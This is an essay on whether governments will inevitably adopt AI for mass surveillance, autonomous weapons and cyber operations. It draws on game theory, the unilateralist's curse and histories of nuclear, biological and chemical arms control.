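# Will surveillance, weapons and cyber uses of advanced AI be adopted whatever restraint is attempted?

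## Which uses of powerful AI would governments put first, and what would it mean to forgo them?

Police and intelligence agencies can use artificial intelligence (AI) for mass surveillance, which monitors whole populations, not only named suspects. Armed forces can build it into weapons. All of them can use it in cyber operations, which break into, spy on or disrupt computer systems. Many people expect governments to adopt these uses whatever companies promise or treaties forbid. That expectation is hard to assess because it can refer to different claims. Someone who says that nobody can stop military AI may mean that somebody will build it, that armies will deploy it, or that governments will use it against their own citizens. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

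### Dual use, and why a general-purpose model is a hard case

A dual-use technology serves both civilian purposes and military or coercive ones. "Coercive" here covers uses by the police and domestic intelligence services, which the definition in export-control rules leaves out. *Double-edged tech*, a mid-2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, takes that narrower definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise, and counts only items, including software, that have both civilian and military uses. The brief found no consensus among states on whether advanced AI is dual-use. It also noted that the Wassenaar rules exempt software "generally available to the public", which makes them awkward to apply to a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser.

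Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, as Vaynman and Volpe wrote in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A net that sweeps debris out of orbit, for example, could pass for an anti-satellite weapon. Technologies differ in how much work it takes to turn the civilian version into the military one, and in how much of that work outsiders can see.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) distinguishes nuclear technology from AI on the grounds that power stations run on low-enriched uranium, while a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A government that wants a bomb therefore has to process its material further. Inspectors still find nuclear programmes hard to interpret, but they have something physical to look for. Civilian and military rockets can often be told apart by their sites. Vaynman and Volpe describe American and Soviet space-launch centres of the 1970s, where liquid-fuelled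 rockets stood above ground, and which looked nothing like the missile silos that both countries dug at isolated ranges. Converting civilian technology to military use also takes time, and the longer it takes, the more likely another state is to notice.

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from very broad data and serves as the base for many different tasks. A government could use one for much of what it wants without rebuilding it. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) attributes the difficulty to how easily a model can be switched from one use to another. A language model that answers customers' questions can also help to analyse intelligence, and one that assists with medical diagnosis could assist with triage on a battlefield. The same ambiguity exists before a model is built, because the computing power that a state sets aside for climate modelling could also run simulations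 for military planning. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that a single cluster of the chips on which companies train models may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argues that AI is dual-use in the way that human intelligence is, because some tasks that require intelligence are harmless and others are not.

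Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that US national security agencies use the company's Claude models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. (The Department of War is the US defence department.) Specialised models built for civilian research can also be used to design weapons. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), in The Ploughshares Monitor, describes how a model that scientists use to find new drugs suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. The article adds that existing controls on chemical agents would prevent or limit some of the work needed to turn these suggestions into weapons.

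Switching a model from civilian to military use is therefore easy, but it still takes some work. According to Hickey, that work includes research for particular military applications, fitting the model to military hardware, and testing. There is presumably little of it when the output is text or code, and much more when the software has to steer a munition. *The Tragedy of Productivity* goes further than this evidence allows when it calls civilian and military AI completely inseparable and says that restricting only the military side is structurally impossible. That may be true of research and of the model itself, but a rule could still restrict what an army does with the model. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, start from a similar premise, that AI is more like electricity than like a submarine, but their conclusion is milder. They argue that a total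 ban on military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit some applications if they were clear about which ones and could check on each other. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a survey of the kinds of AI system found in armed forces, objects to any debate about regulating "AI" as such, because the word covers too many different things even within the military.

### Priority uses and what AI adds to them

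Governments buy AI for many purposes, and they could drop most of them without much regret. A priority use is one that a government puts first because it bears on winning wars, preventing attacks or keeping power. Tracking enemy submarines is an example, unlike translating tax forms. This is a working term with no legal standing. It means only that governments would lose something they value highly by giving the use up, and it leaves open whether they will adopt it. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states resist controls on weapons of high military value even when those weapons do great harm. The wish to keep power can also favour a ban, and they cite the papal bans on the crossbow as a case of leaders outlawing a weapon that threatened them.

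In surveillance, AI mainly adds the ability to read everything an agency collects. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, distinguishes two jobs a private detective might do. He can follow someone and report where she went, whom she met and what she bought, or he can bug her home and report what she said. Phones, credit cards and e-mail services made the first job easy long ago because they routinely record movements, purchases and contacts. The second still required people to listen to the recordings and make sense of them, so an agency could examine only a sample of the conversations it collected.

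Language models can summarise an hour-long meeting on a page and sort millions of conversations by topic, and an agency can run as many copies as it has computers for. If it has kept the recordings, it can also find out who discussed a subject last month, even if it suspected no one at the time. Schneier lists finding people who are plotting a crime alongside finding people who plan to attend a protest. Surveillance is therefore a priority use on two grounds, preventing crime and monitoring protest, and an outsider may be unable to tell which of them motivates a government.

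Much of the data that AI surveillance would use is already for sale. Amodei pointed out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these records into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a similar case to a federal appeals court in a brief supporting Anthropic. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the brief, warns of invaded privacy, chilled speech and discriminatory profiling. These sources are advocates trying to win a case, and Schneier is largely forecasting. He grants that the tools miss things and make mistakes, as human analysts do. But an agency may still get more value from an error-prone tool that covers everything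 than from a careful review of a small fraction.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Part of its appeal is speed, since software can pick out a target and act on it sooner than a crew that has to pass images and orders back and forth. It can also work without a communications link. Pilots lose control of a remotely piloted drone when a jammer cuts its signal, and radio links are unreliable under water. Brundage and colleagues wrote that autonomous vehicles might operate in both settings, and added that no team of people could realistically choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm.

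For autonomous weapons, the dual-use problem is less about general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues remarked that a drone that delivers parcels on its own need not differ greatly from one that delivers explosives. Face recognition and navigation software also long predate today's language models. Amodei said in February 2026 that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. But an army could field such weapons using narrower software, which limits on the most advanced models would not cover.

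To carry out a cyber operation, an attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Both steps used to require scarce skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between many crude attacks and a few good ones. Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that automation would ease that trade-off. By January 2026, *The LLM Mirage*, a paper on controls against the weaponisation of AI, was recommending that regulators test whether AI agents can identify flaws in large bodies of code, discover flaws unknown to the software's maker, and write working exploits unaided. Defenders and attackers do the same work to find a flaw, so civilian and hostile uses differ only in the last step, when a defender repairs the flaw or an attacker exploits it.

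### Four things that forgoing can mean

Restraint is a decision not to develop, deploy or use a technology that the actor could have and has reason to want. A country that lacks the chips to train a large model is not showing restraint when it doesn't train one, and neither is an army that scraps a weapon because it fails in trials.

A government can forgo a use of AI by not developing it. Lamberth and Scharre distinguish two ways to do this. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep states away from the underlying technology, whereas the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid states to develop or produce the weapons but don't restrict the technology behind them. Applied to AI, the nuclear approach would mean not training capable models, and the landmine approach would mean not building a targeting system out of them.

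A government can also develop a weapon but not deploy it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs during the Cold War, without any formal agreement. Or a government can deploy a weapon but not use it, or not use it in certain ways. The Hague Convention of 1907, for example, did not ban aircraft but forbade using them to bombard undefended cities.

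Delay differs from refusal because the actor intends to go ahead once some condition holds. Amodei's two objections to the Department of War's terms illustrate the difference. He refused mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence but that today's systems are not reliable enough, and he offered to help improve them. Better engineering would remove much of his objection to autonomous weapons without affecting his objection to surveillance.

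A fast car illustrates the differences. Someone may never buy one, may buy one and leave it in the garage, may drive it within the speed limit, or may wait to buy one until she has passed her test. Manufacturers will always build fast cars, but that is no reason to think that she will speed past a school. Proof that most drivers respect the limit also wouldn't show that anyone could close the factories.

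The stages still affect one another. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces have come to rely on it. With general-purpose AI, companies will probably develop capable models for commercial reasons whatever armies decide, so restraint has to apply mainly to deployment and use. Outsiders have much less to inspect when a government decides not to run a model over its citizens' messages than when it decides not to build a missile.

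### Three proposed drivers, and how to check them

People who expect adoption usually say that a threat will force it. A driver here means a threat or rivalry without which adoption would have come later, been smaller or not happened at all.

A terrorist attack supposedly frightens the public, legislatures respond with emergency laws, and police and intelligence agencies acquire tools to match their new powers. A 2026 Spokesman-Review article on surveillance and AI described a collection tactic that can yield valuable intelligence on terrorists but that critics say also sweeps up information on Americans without a warrant.

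Great-power conflict is supposed to push governments to arm because they fear falling behind. A government can have this fear simply because it cannot rule out that its rival is arming. Hickey argues that foundation models make the fear worse, because a rival's civilian adoption is hard to tell from military preparation. Daley adds that if a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting advantage, the leading state would have little reason to join even a modest monitoring scheme.

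Small bad actors are individuals, criminal groups or terrorist cells that intend serious harm but lack a state's resources. They are supposed to drive adoption as destructive tools spread, either by using AI themselves or by leading states to use it to watch for them or defend against them. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to increase the number of people able to carry out a given attack, and pointed to the Islamic State, which could attack from the air once hobby drones became cheap. The Ploughshares Monitor countered in 2023 that sophisticated AI weapons were still difficult to develop and that such groups would struggle to get the hardware. A terrorist cell can figure in two of these accounts, since the driver is terrorism when a state acts because an attack has frightened the public, and the spread of dangerous tools when it acts because they have become easy to obtain.

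A threat and a new technology often appear in the same decade without one having caused the other. Three checks help to tell:

1. Did adoption follow the threat in time? A programme that an agency had already planned and paid for before an attack does not owe its existence to the attack, even if ministers announce it the week after.
2. Was adoption larger where the threat was larger? If countries that face little terrorism buy the same cameras and software as countries that face a great deal, terrorism explains little of the buying.
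3. Would profit, ordinary policing or bureaucratic interest have produced the adoption anyway? Vendors want sales, police forces want to solve burglaries, and agencies want budgets.

The question about other motives is the hardest to answer because it concerns a history that did not happen. Vaynman and Volpe face a related difficulty when they isolate the effect of technology on arms control; they reason with "all else being equal" and do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Surveillance shows how much other motives can matter. Schneier calls surveillance the business model of the internet, and expects companies to analyse private conversations because advertisers will demand it. Much of the data that agencies now buy would therefore exist even if no terrorist had ever struck. The market for it would remain if the threat of terrorism were removed, though terrorism would still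 count as a driver if it led agencies to buy sooner or buy more.

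## Why do some people think restraint cannot work?

People who expect adoption whatever anyone promises seldom claim that governments are reckless. They argue that a government may sincerely prefer a world without autonomous weapons and still build them, because it cannot control what its rivals do. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The use gives a decisive advantage to whoever adopts it.
2. Rivals can obtain it.
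3. No government can check whether a rival that promised to abstain has kept its word.
4. Being the only one to abstain would cost more than a government can tolerate.
5. Therefore each government adopts, even if all of them would be better off if none did.

### Who makes the argument

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a voluntary moratorium on AI development would not work. Under such proposals, the major powers would halt development once tests showed that a model had hazardous capabilities such as hacking. They object that armed forces want exactly those capabilities, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless" because each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They also call large-scale production of drones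 and robots "near-inevitable" for any state that wants to defend its position in future wars.

They still support some limits. They want the great powers to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and they want human commanders to explicitly approve severe or escalatory attacks. They object to relying on promises between rivals that nothing enforces. Instead, they propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that sought AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to disable the project, by hacking it or, at the extreme, by striking the data centre.

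*The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper by Ali Dasdan, reaches a gloomier conclusion by considering two cases. If competitors hold back, an actor that accelerates gains a first-mover lead. If competitors accelerate, it has to accelerate too or fall behind. It therefore accelerates either way. The paper goes on to compare AI with nuclear weapons and with chemical and biological ones on eight dimensions, and calls AI a "structural outlier" because it comes out worst on all of them:

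- AI has extreme strategic value.
- Its civilian and military versions are inseparable.
- Inspectors cannot observe software.
- Leading in AI brings prestige, whereas chemical weapons bring disgrace.
- Entry barriers are low.
- Nothing can substitute for it.
- Governments have years to respond, where they once had decades.
- Economic and military motives push in the same direction.

The paper's eight reasons make a weaker case than their number suggests, because three of them (strategic value, inseparability and the convergence of motives) rest largely on the fact that AI is useful in both commerce and war. Entry barriers are low only in relative terms, since the paper puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The paper is also about developing systems that approach or exceed human-level intelligence. This bears on whether somebody will build such systems,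 but much less on whether a police force will use one to analyse phone records.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described a slower mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a course of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Dafoe explains how this could be true through "military–economic adaptationism", in which military and economic competition confines technology and society to certain paths. Nobody has to calculate anything for this to happen, because societies that pass up a useful technology either lose wars and markets to those that adopted it or copy them before that happens.

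Dafoe also held that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending above all on the scale of analysis. Competition might determine what most armies look like after a century while leaving one government free to refuse a particular weapon for decades. His mechanism therefore supports a claim about the long run, but people who call military AI inevitable usually mean the next few years.

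### Two games that differ by one number

A simple game shows how much the conclusion depends on the premises. Two rival states each choose whether to adopt a military use of AI or refrain. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the other faces the same values. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
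|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| It adopts alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both adopt | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

Pessimists have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. If its rival shows restraint, a state gets a payoff of 4 by adopting the technology and 3 by showing restraint too. If the rival adopts, the state gets 1 by adopting and 0 by showing restraint. Adoption is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. Both states therefore adopt and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had shown restraint.

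Now suppose that the two states have agreed to abstain, that a cheat gets caught with probability *p*, and that a state caught cheating loses 2 points through sanctions or retaliation. Cheating on a rival that keeps its word is then worth 4 − 2*p* on average. Restraint is worth 3, so it is the better choice when *p* exceeds 0.5. More generally, if the penalty is *c* points, restraint is better when *p* exceeds 1/*c*. A penalty of 4 points deters cheating if the chance of detection is above one in four, while a penalty of 1 point or less never deters it. Inspection that misses most cheating can therefore still work if the punishment is heavy enough.

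Detection may not be enough if the states distrust each other. Suppose a state is penalised only for cheating on a rival that is complying. Adoption is then still the best response to a rival that adopts. If *p* is the chance of detection and *q* is the probability a state assigns to its rival's restraint, the state expects a payoff of 3*q* from restraint and *q*(4 − 2*p*) + (1 − *q*) from adoption. Restraint is better only when *p* × *q* exceeds 0.5. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, each state would have to think the other more than 62.5 per cent likely to comply.

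Rivals also usually face each other more than once. *The Tragedy of Productivity* discusses the folk theorem, a result in game theory which shows that repetition can sustain cooperation if the players are patient, can observe each other's actions and have no fixed last round. Suppose a state responds to any breach by adopting the technology permanently. With the values in the table, a state that cheats then gains 1 point once and loses 2 points in every later round. Cheating leaves it no better off as long as each round counts at least a third as much as the one before. This deterrent fails if the breach stays hidden, or if adopting alone for one round wins the whole contest and leaves the victim no later round in which to retaliate. The argument that restraint cannot work therefore depends a good deal on the advantage being decisive.

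The stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, changes only the value of adopting alone, from 4 to 2. A state might value lone adoption less because the weapon is unreliable, or because it would provoke the rival into a dangerous response. Each state now does best by matching its rival, since restraint is worth 3 rather than 2 when the rival restrains, while adoption is still better when the rival adopts. A state that thinks its rival will restrain with probability *q* expects 3*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from adoption, so restraint is better when *q* exceeds 0.5. Mutual restraint does not require punishment, although inspection would help by giving each side reason to trust the other.

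In both games, the worst outcome for either side is to show restraint while the other adopts. Fear of that outcome is therefore not enough to make adoption inevitable. Anyone who thinks adoption is inevitable must also claim either that adopting alone is better than mutual restraint and goes unpunished, or that the two sides distrust each other too much to settle on restraint.

If the threat of sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose, takes 2 points off the value of adopting alone, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But they propose sabotage as a response to bids for AI dominance, which a rival might believe threatened its survival. A state is unlikely to attack a rival's data centre just because the rival uses AI to sort intercepted phone calls.

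Both games also assume that each government prefers mutual restraint to mutual adoption. That is plausible for weapons, but much less so for domestic surveillance. A government that watches its citizens to stay in power may want to do so whatever its neighbours do. It faces no dilemma that a treaty could solve, so any restraint would have to come from courts, legislatures or voters.

### When someone else will do it

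Companies and engineers often meet a different version of the argument, the replacement argument, which holds that refusing to supply or build something changes nothing because someone else will. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on technologies that were delayed or abandoned, reports a stronger form, in which delay leaves the field to less scrupulous developers. On that view a refusal does harm because the people who care most about safety drop out. Both forms assume that the replacement is about as capable as whoever refused and arrives about as soon.

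The most willing actor can decide for everyone even without rivalry or profit. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who care only about the common good, each acting on her own judgement and able to take a step that affects all the others. The step is still taken more often than it should be, because only one agent has to overestimate its benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) opens with the similar case of an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

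The effect grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose that publishing a type of AI model would do more harm than good, and that each developer who has one has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging this and publishing it. With ten developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and with twenty it is about 88 per cent. If the developers tend to make the same mistakes, the risk grows more slowly.

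Agents who know about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it, as a sensible bidder lowers her bid, so *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to the common belief that the curse affects all agents as such. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which agents give weight to what the rest of the group thinks. But they concede, as a critic points out in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, that the historical record does not support this principle.

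For governments, the unilateralist's curse matters most where one act settles the question for everybody. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back, and anyone may then use the model. An army that fields an autonomous weapon puts pressure on other armies, but each still decides whether to field its own. The curse therefore makes it more likely that somebody will release a dangerous capability, but gives little reason to think that every government will use it.

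### How well the premises hold up

States often overestimate how much a new weapon will help them. The military historian Trevor Dupuy thought technology was important in war but did not believe it had decided battles by itself, with nuclear weapons a possible exception, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*. The Strategy Bridge's *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* notes that most innovations of the Second World War improved or extended existing weapons, though radar, nuclear weapons, missiles and early computers did not. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War and that Germany then overtook it by adopting tanks systematically. If the advantage goes to whoever integrates a technology best, an army that starts a little late may not suffer much.

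Defenders of the premise can answer that AI is one of the exceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up all later military innovation, so its sole owner might overwhelm everyone else. That is a reason to fear a rival's monopoly on a system that does not yet exist, but it has little bearing on software that picks targets for a drone. A more modest defence works better for present uses. Even an advantage that isn't decisive creates a prisoner's dilemma if it makes adopting alone better than mutual restraint, and an army at war will take a small advantage if it can get one.

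Rivals can often obtain the technology, but people tend to conclude too much from this. That someone will obtain it does not mean that everyone will, or that it will happen soon. If only three states can build a system, they can negotiate over it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that few companies can make the chips on which leading models run, and they defend export controls partly because these give governments time to strengthen their defences.

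Such bottlenecks may not last. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that it says matched leading models' reasoning in early 2025 with far more efficient training. The paper also accepts that leads may be temporary, because others can copy, steal or rediscover what the leader has. This supports the premise that rivals can catch up, but it weakens the premise of a decisive advantage, since a lead that soon disappears is worth less. A defender of the argument can still reply that one adopter is enough if it is the main rival.

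Most of the methods that Hendrycks and colleagues describe for checking compliance locate hardware, so they could help to enforce a limit on training very large models, but not a limit on what governments do with a finished one. They write that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres, that tamper-evident cameras could confirm that declared chips remain in place, and that chips could report their approximate location. They also consider AI inspectors that would examine a site's code and report only whether it complies, though they call this idea speculative.

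Limits on autonomous weapons are also hard to verify, because whether a drone is autonomous depends on its software. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that states won't share targeting code because it would reveal weaknesses to their enemies. This is the pessimists' strongest argument. But the prisoner's dilemma showed that a heavy penalty can deter cheating even when detection is unreliable, so the argument has to assume that the chance of detection is too low for the available penalty to deter it.

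How much a state would lose by abstaining alone depends on what it could use instead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists the lack of substitutes as one of AI's eight disadvantages. That may be true of AI as a whole, but it need not be true of each use. An army without autonomous drones can still fly remotely piloted ones, at least until the enemy jams them. The paper's main evidence for runaway competition is the war in Ukraine, where deployment rose from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite earlier talks on weapons governance. But most of those drones were remotely piloted, as the paper says. The two sides were also at war and had no agreement to abstain, so their behaviour doesn't show whether a peacetime agreement would have held.

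Even in the stag hunt, restraint is harder when a state loses more by restraining alone. If restraining alone is worth −5 instead of 0, a state has to think its rival about 86 per cent likely to restrain before it will do the same. Fear can also lead officials to accept more risk. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic test. They worry that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or higher risk of losing control of the technology if the alternative were to fall behind.

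A belief in inevitability can also bring about what it predicts. Suppose two governments are in a stag hunt, and advisers tell each that the other is bound to adopt. Both then adopt, and the advisers appear to have been right. In a prisoner's dilemma without detection, both would have adopted whatever the advisers said. People can form such beliefs without good evidence, and Dotson (2015) studies the social processes that lead them to regard technologies as obligatory or unavoidable.

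People underestimate how often states have shown restraint, partly because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't. The Verfassungsblog essay argues that unbuilt technologies become obscure footnotes, while failures of arms control are remembered. When a state does give up a technology, observers also tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, which makes restraint look rarer still.

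The essay does not conclude that restraint will be easy for AI. In the past, single states found restraint easier when development was long, the payoff was uncertain and there were no profitable uses along the way, when one institution had control, and when the public was averse to the technology. These conditions are weak or absent for AI. A pessimist can add that a government that wrongly trusts its rival gets the worst result in either game, so it may adopt the technology as a precaution even when it thinks its rival will probably hold back.

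## Have states given up powerful weapons before?

States have given up powerful weapons many times, sometimes without any promise from their rivals, but they have rarely all given up the same one. Most states that explored nuclear weapons stopped before they had one, but nine states have them today. Almost every state has renounced poison gas, yet a few have used it since. Rules that let armed forces keep a weapon and limit only how they use it have worked least well, and the best-known ones collapsed in the world wars.

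Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the present. They describe arms control as the exception, since states mostly compete without it. They count a measure as successful if it restrained states' behavior, even if some cheated. This standard is lenient, but cheating by a few states does not show that every government adopts a weapon.

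### Nuclear weapons

States show the most restraint when they never build a weapon. According to Verfassungsblog, states have undertaken or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If each programme belonged to a different state, roughly three-quarters ended without a lasting arsenal.

Not all of these cases show restraint. A government that only discussed a bomb gave up little, and some governments were forced to stop. Rosenthal and Stern's *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (2019), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, gives two examples of force. The United Nations had Iraq's programme dismantled or destroyed after the 1991 Gulf War, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. But Libya gave up its programme voluntarily in 2004.

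Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme before it had built a bomb. It began research soon after Hiroshima. It was neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union and had its own uranium, and its engineers planned reactors that could produce plutonium as well as energy. Military commanders pressed for a bomb in the 1950s, but the governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against it. The government postponed the decision and meanwhile allowed research that was officially limited to protection against nuclear weapons but included much work useful for building them. Commanders gradually realised that a bomb would compete with aircraft and other conventional forces for money. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and wound the programme down, even though the Soviet Union remained a nuclear-armed neighbour.

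President F. W. de Klerk revealed to parliament in March 1993 that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. He said that the government had wanted a deterrent because it feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa, faced Cuban troops in Angola and could not count on outside help. If a crisis came, the government planned to tell a major power such as the United States about the bombs, hoping it would intervene. By the time de Klerk took office in 1989, the Cubans had agreed to leave and the Cold War was ending. He ordered the bombs dismantled, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. He argued that the arsenal had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. Many observers suspect that white leaders also didn't want a Black majority government to inherit it. On either account, South Africa disarmed after the threat had receded, so its case is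 weak evidence of what a government that still felt threatened would do.

Rosenthal and Stern add Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up and then gave them up. These states gave up less than South Africa did, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine received assurances about its borders in 1994, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Other governments may conclude that Ukraine was wrong to give up its weapons.

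John F. Kennedy expected far more nuclear states than there are. In 1960 he warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964, according to Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003), a collection of his remarks. At the end of 1964 there were five. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) feared there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and imagined a later president facing "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

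Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and said this would happen "unless we are successful". So his figures were a warning about what would follow if diplomacy failed, not a simple forecast. But Scharre and Lamberth report that many people around 1970 did expect 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades. The spread slowed even as the technology became easier to obtain. Five states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1964, and only four more of today's nuclear states have acquired them in the six decades since.

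Rosenthal and Stern explain why many states did not build nuclear weapons partly by limits on what they could get, such as export controls and inspections, and partly by limits on what they wanted. Japan and the members of NATO could rely on American protection, so they had less reason to build their own bombs. This makes the nuclear record a less encouraging precedent, because many of the states that abstained were still protected by another country's nuclear weapons.

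The great powers showed much less restraint. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan, proposed that a United Nations authority should own every uranium mine and every plant that made material for bombs. Scientists and much of the public supported the proposal, but the powers never agreed on it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. None of the first five nuclear states has disarmed. They did drop some designs. Verfassungsblog lists radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Teller's bomb had no obvious military use, so giving it up was a small sacrifice.

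The number of nuclear warheads fell after the Cold War, mainly because Russia and the United States dismantled old ones faster than they deployed new ones. SIPRI estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026 and expects the total to start rising again. Its director, Karim Haggag, said that influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

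### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers doubted that the weapons were of much military use, because germs act slowly and may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and it had no interest in perfecting a cheap means of mass killing that poorer countries could copy.

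The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, which goes well beyond a ban on use. But it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention while building a second, larger generation of its biological weapons programme. Scharre and Lamberth describe a massive, highly secret effort that continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their work better.

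The history of Soviet and American biological weapons is close to what pessimists about AI predict. Neither country could check on the other. The United States kept its promise, while the Soviet Union suspected a trick and cheated on a vast scale. But the United States did not restart its own programme, either when it grew suspicious or after President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed. The argument for inevitability depends on states being unable to tolerate abstaining alone, yet the United States did so for two decades because its nuclear weapons already served the purposes that biological weapons might have served.

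### Chemical weapons

European states banned projectiles whose purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas at The Hague in 1899. The ban failed in the First World War. France used tear gas grenades in August 1914 and Germany tried irritant shells, both with little effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the French lines. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. Within months Britain was also using chlorine, and both sides soon fired gas from artillery.

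Gas terrified soldiers in the First World War but didn't decide it. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, because masks and other protection reduced its effect. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Many governments also declared that they would no longer feel bound by the protocol if an enemy used gas first.

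When the Second World War began, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, they did not use gas on Europe's battlefields, even while they were destroying one another's cities. Britain planned to gas enemy-held ports if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using gas in an invasion of Japan, but neither plan went ahead.

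Countries that could not retaliate with chemical weapons had no such protection. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, but it sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Japan used gas against China, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used chemical weapons extensively in the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, though the evidence is much stronger for Iraq, which was a party to the protocol. Germany killed many of the millions of Holocaust victims in gas chambers, but it did not use gas against the armies that could have retaliated.

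The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing, producing and keeping chemical weapons, as well as using them. Its members must destroy their stocks under international inspection. By 2022 they had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Few other agreements have removed a whole class of weapon from the arsenals of great powers.

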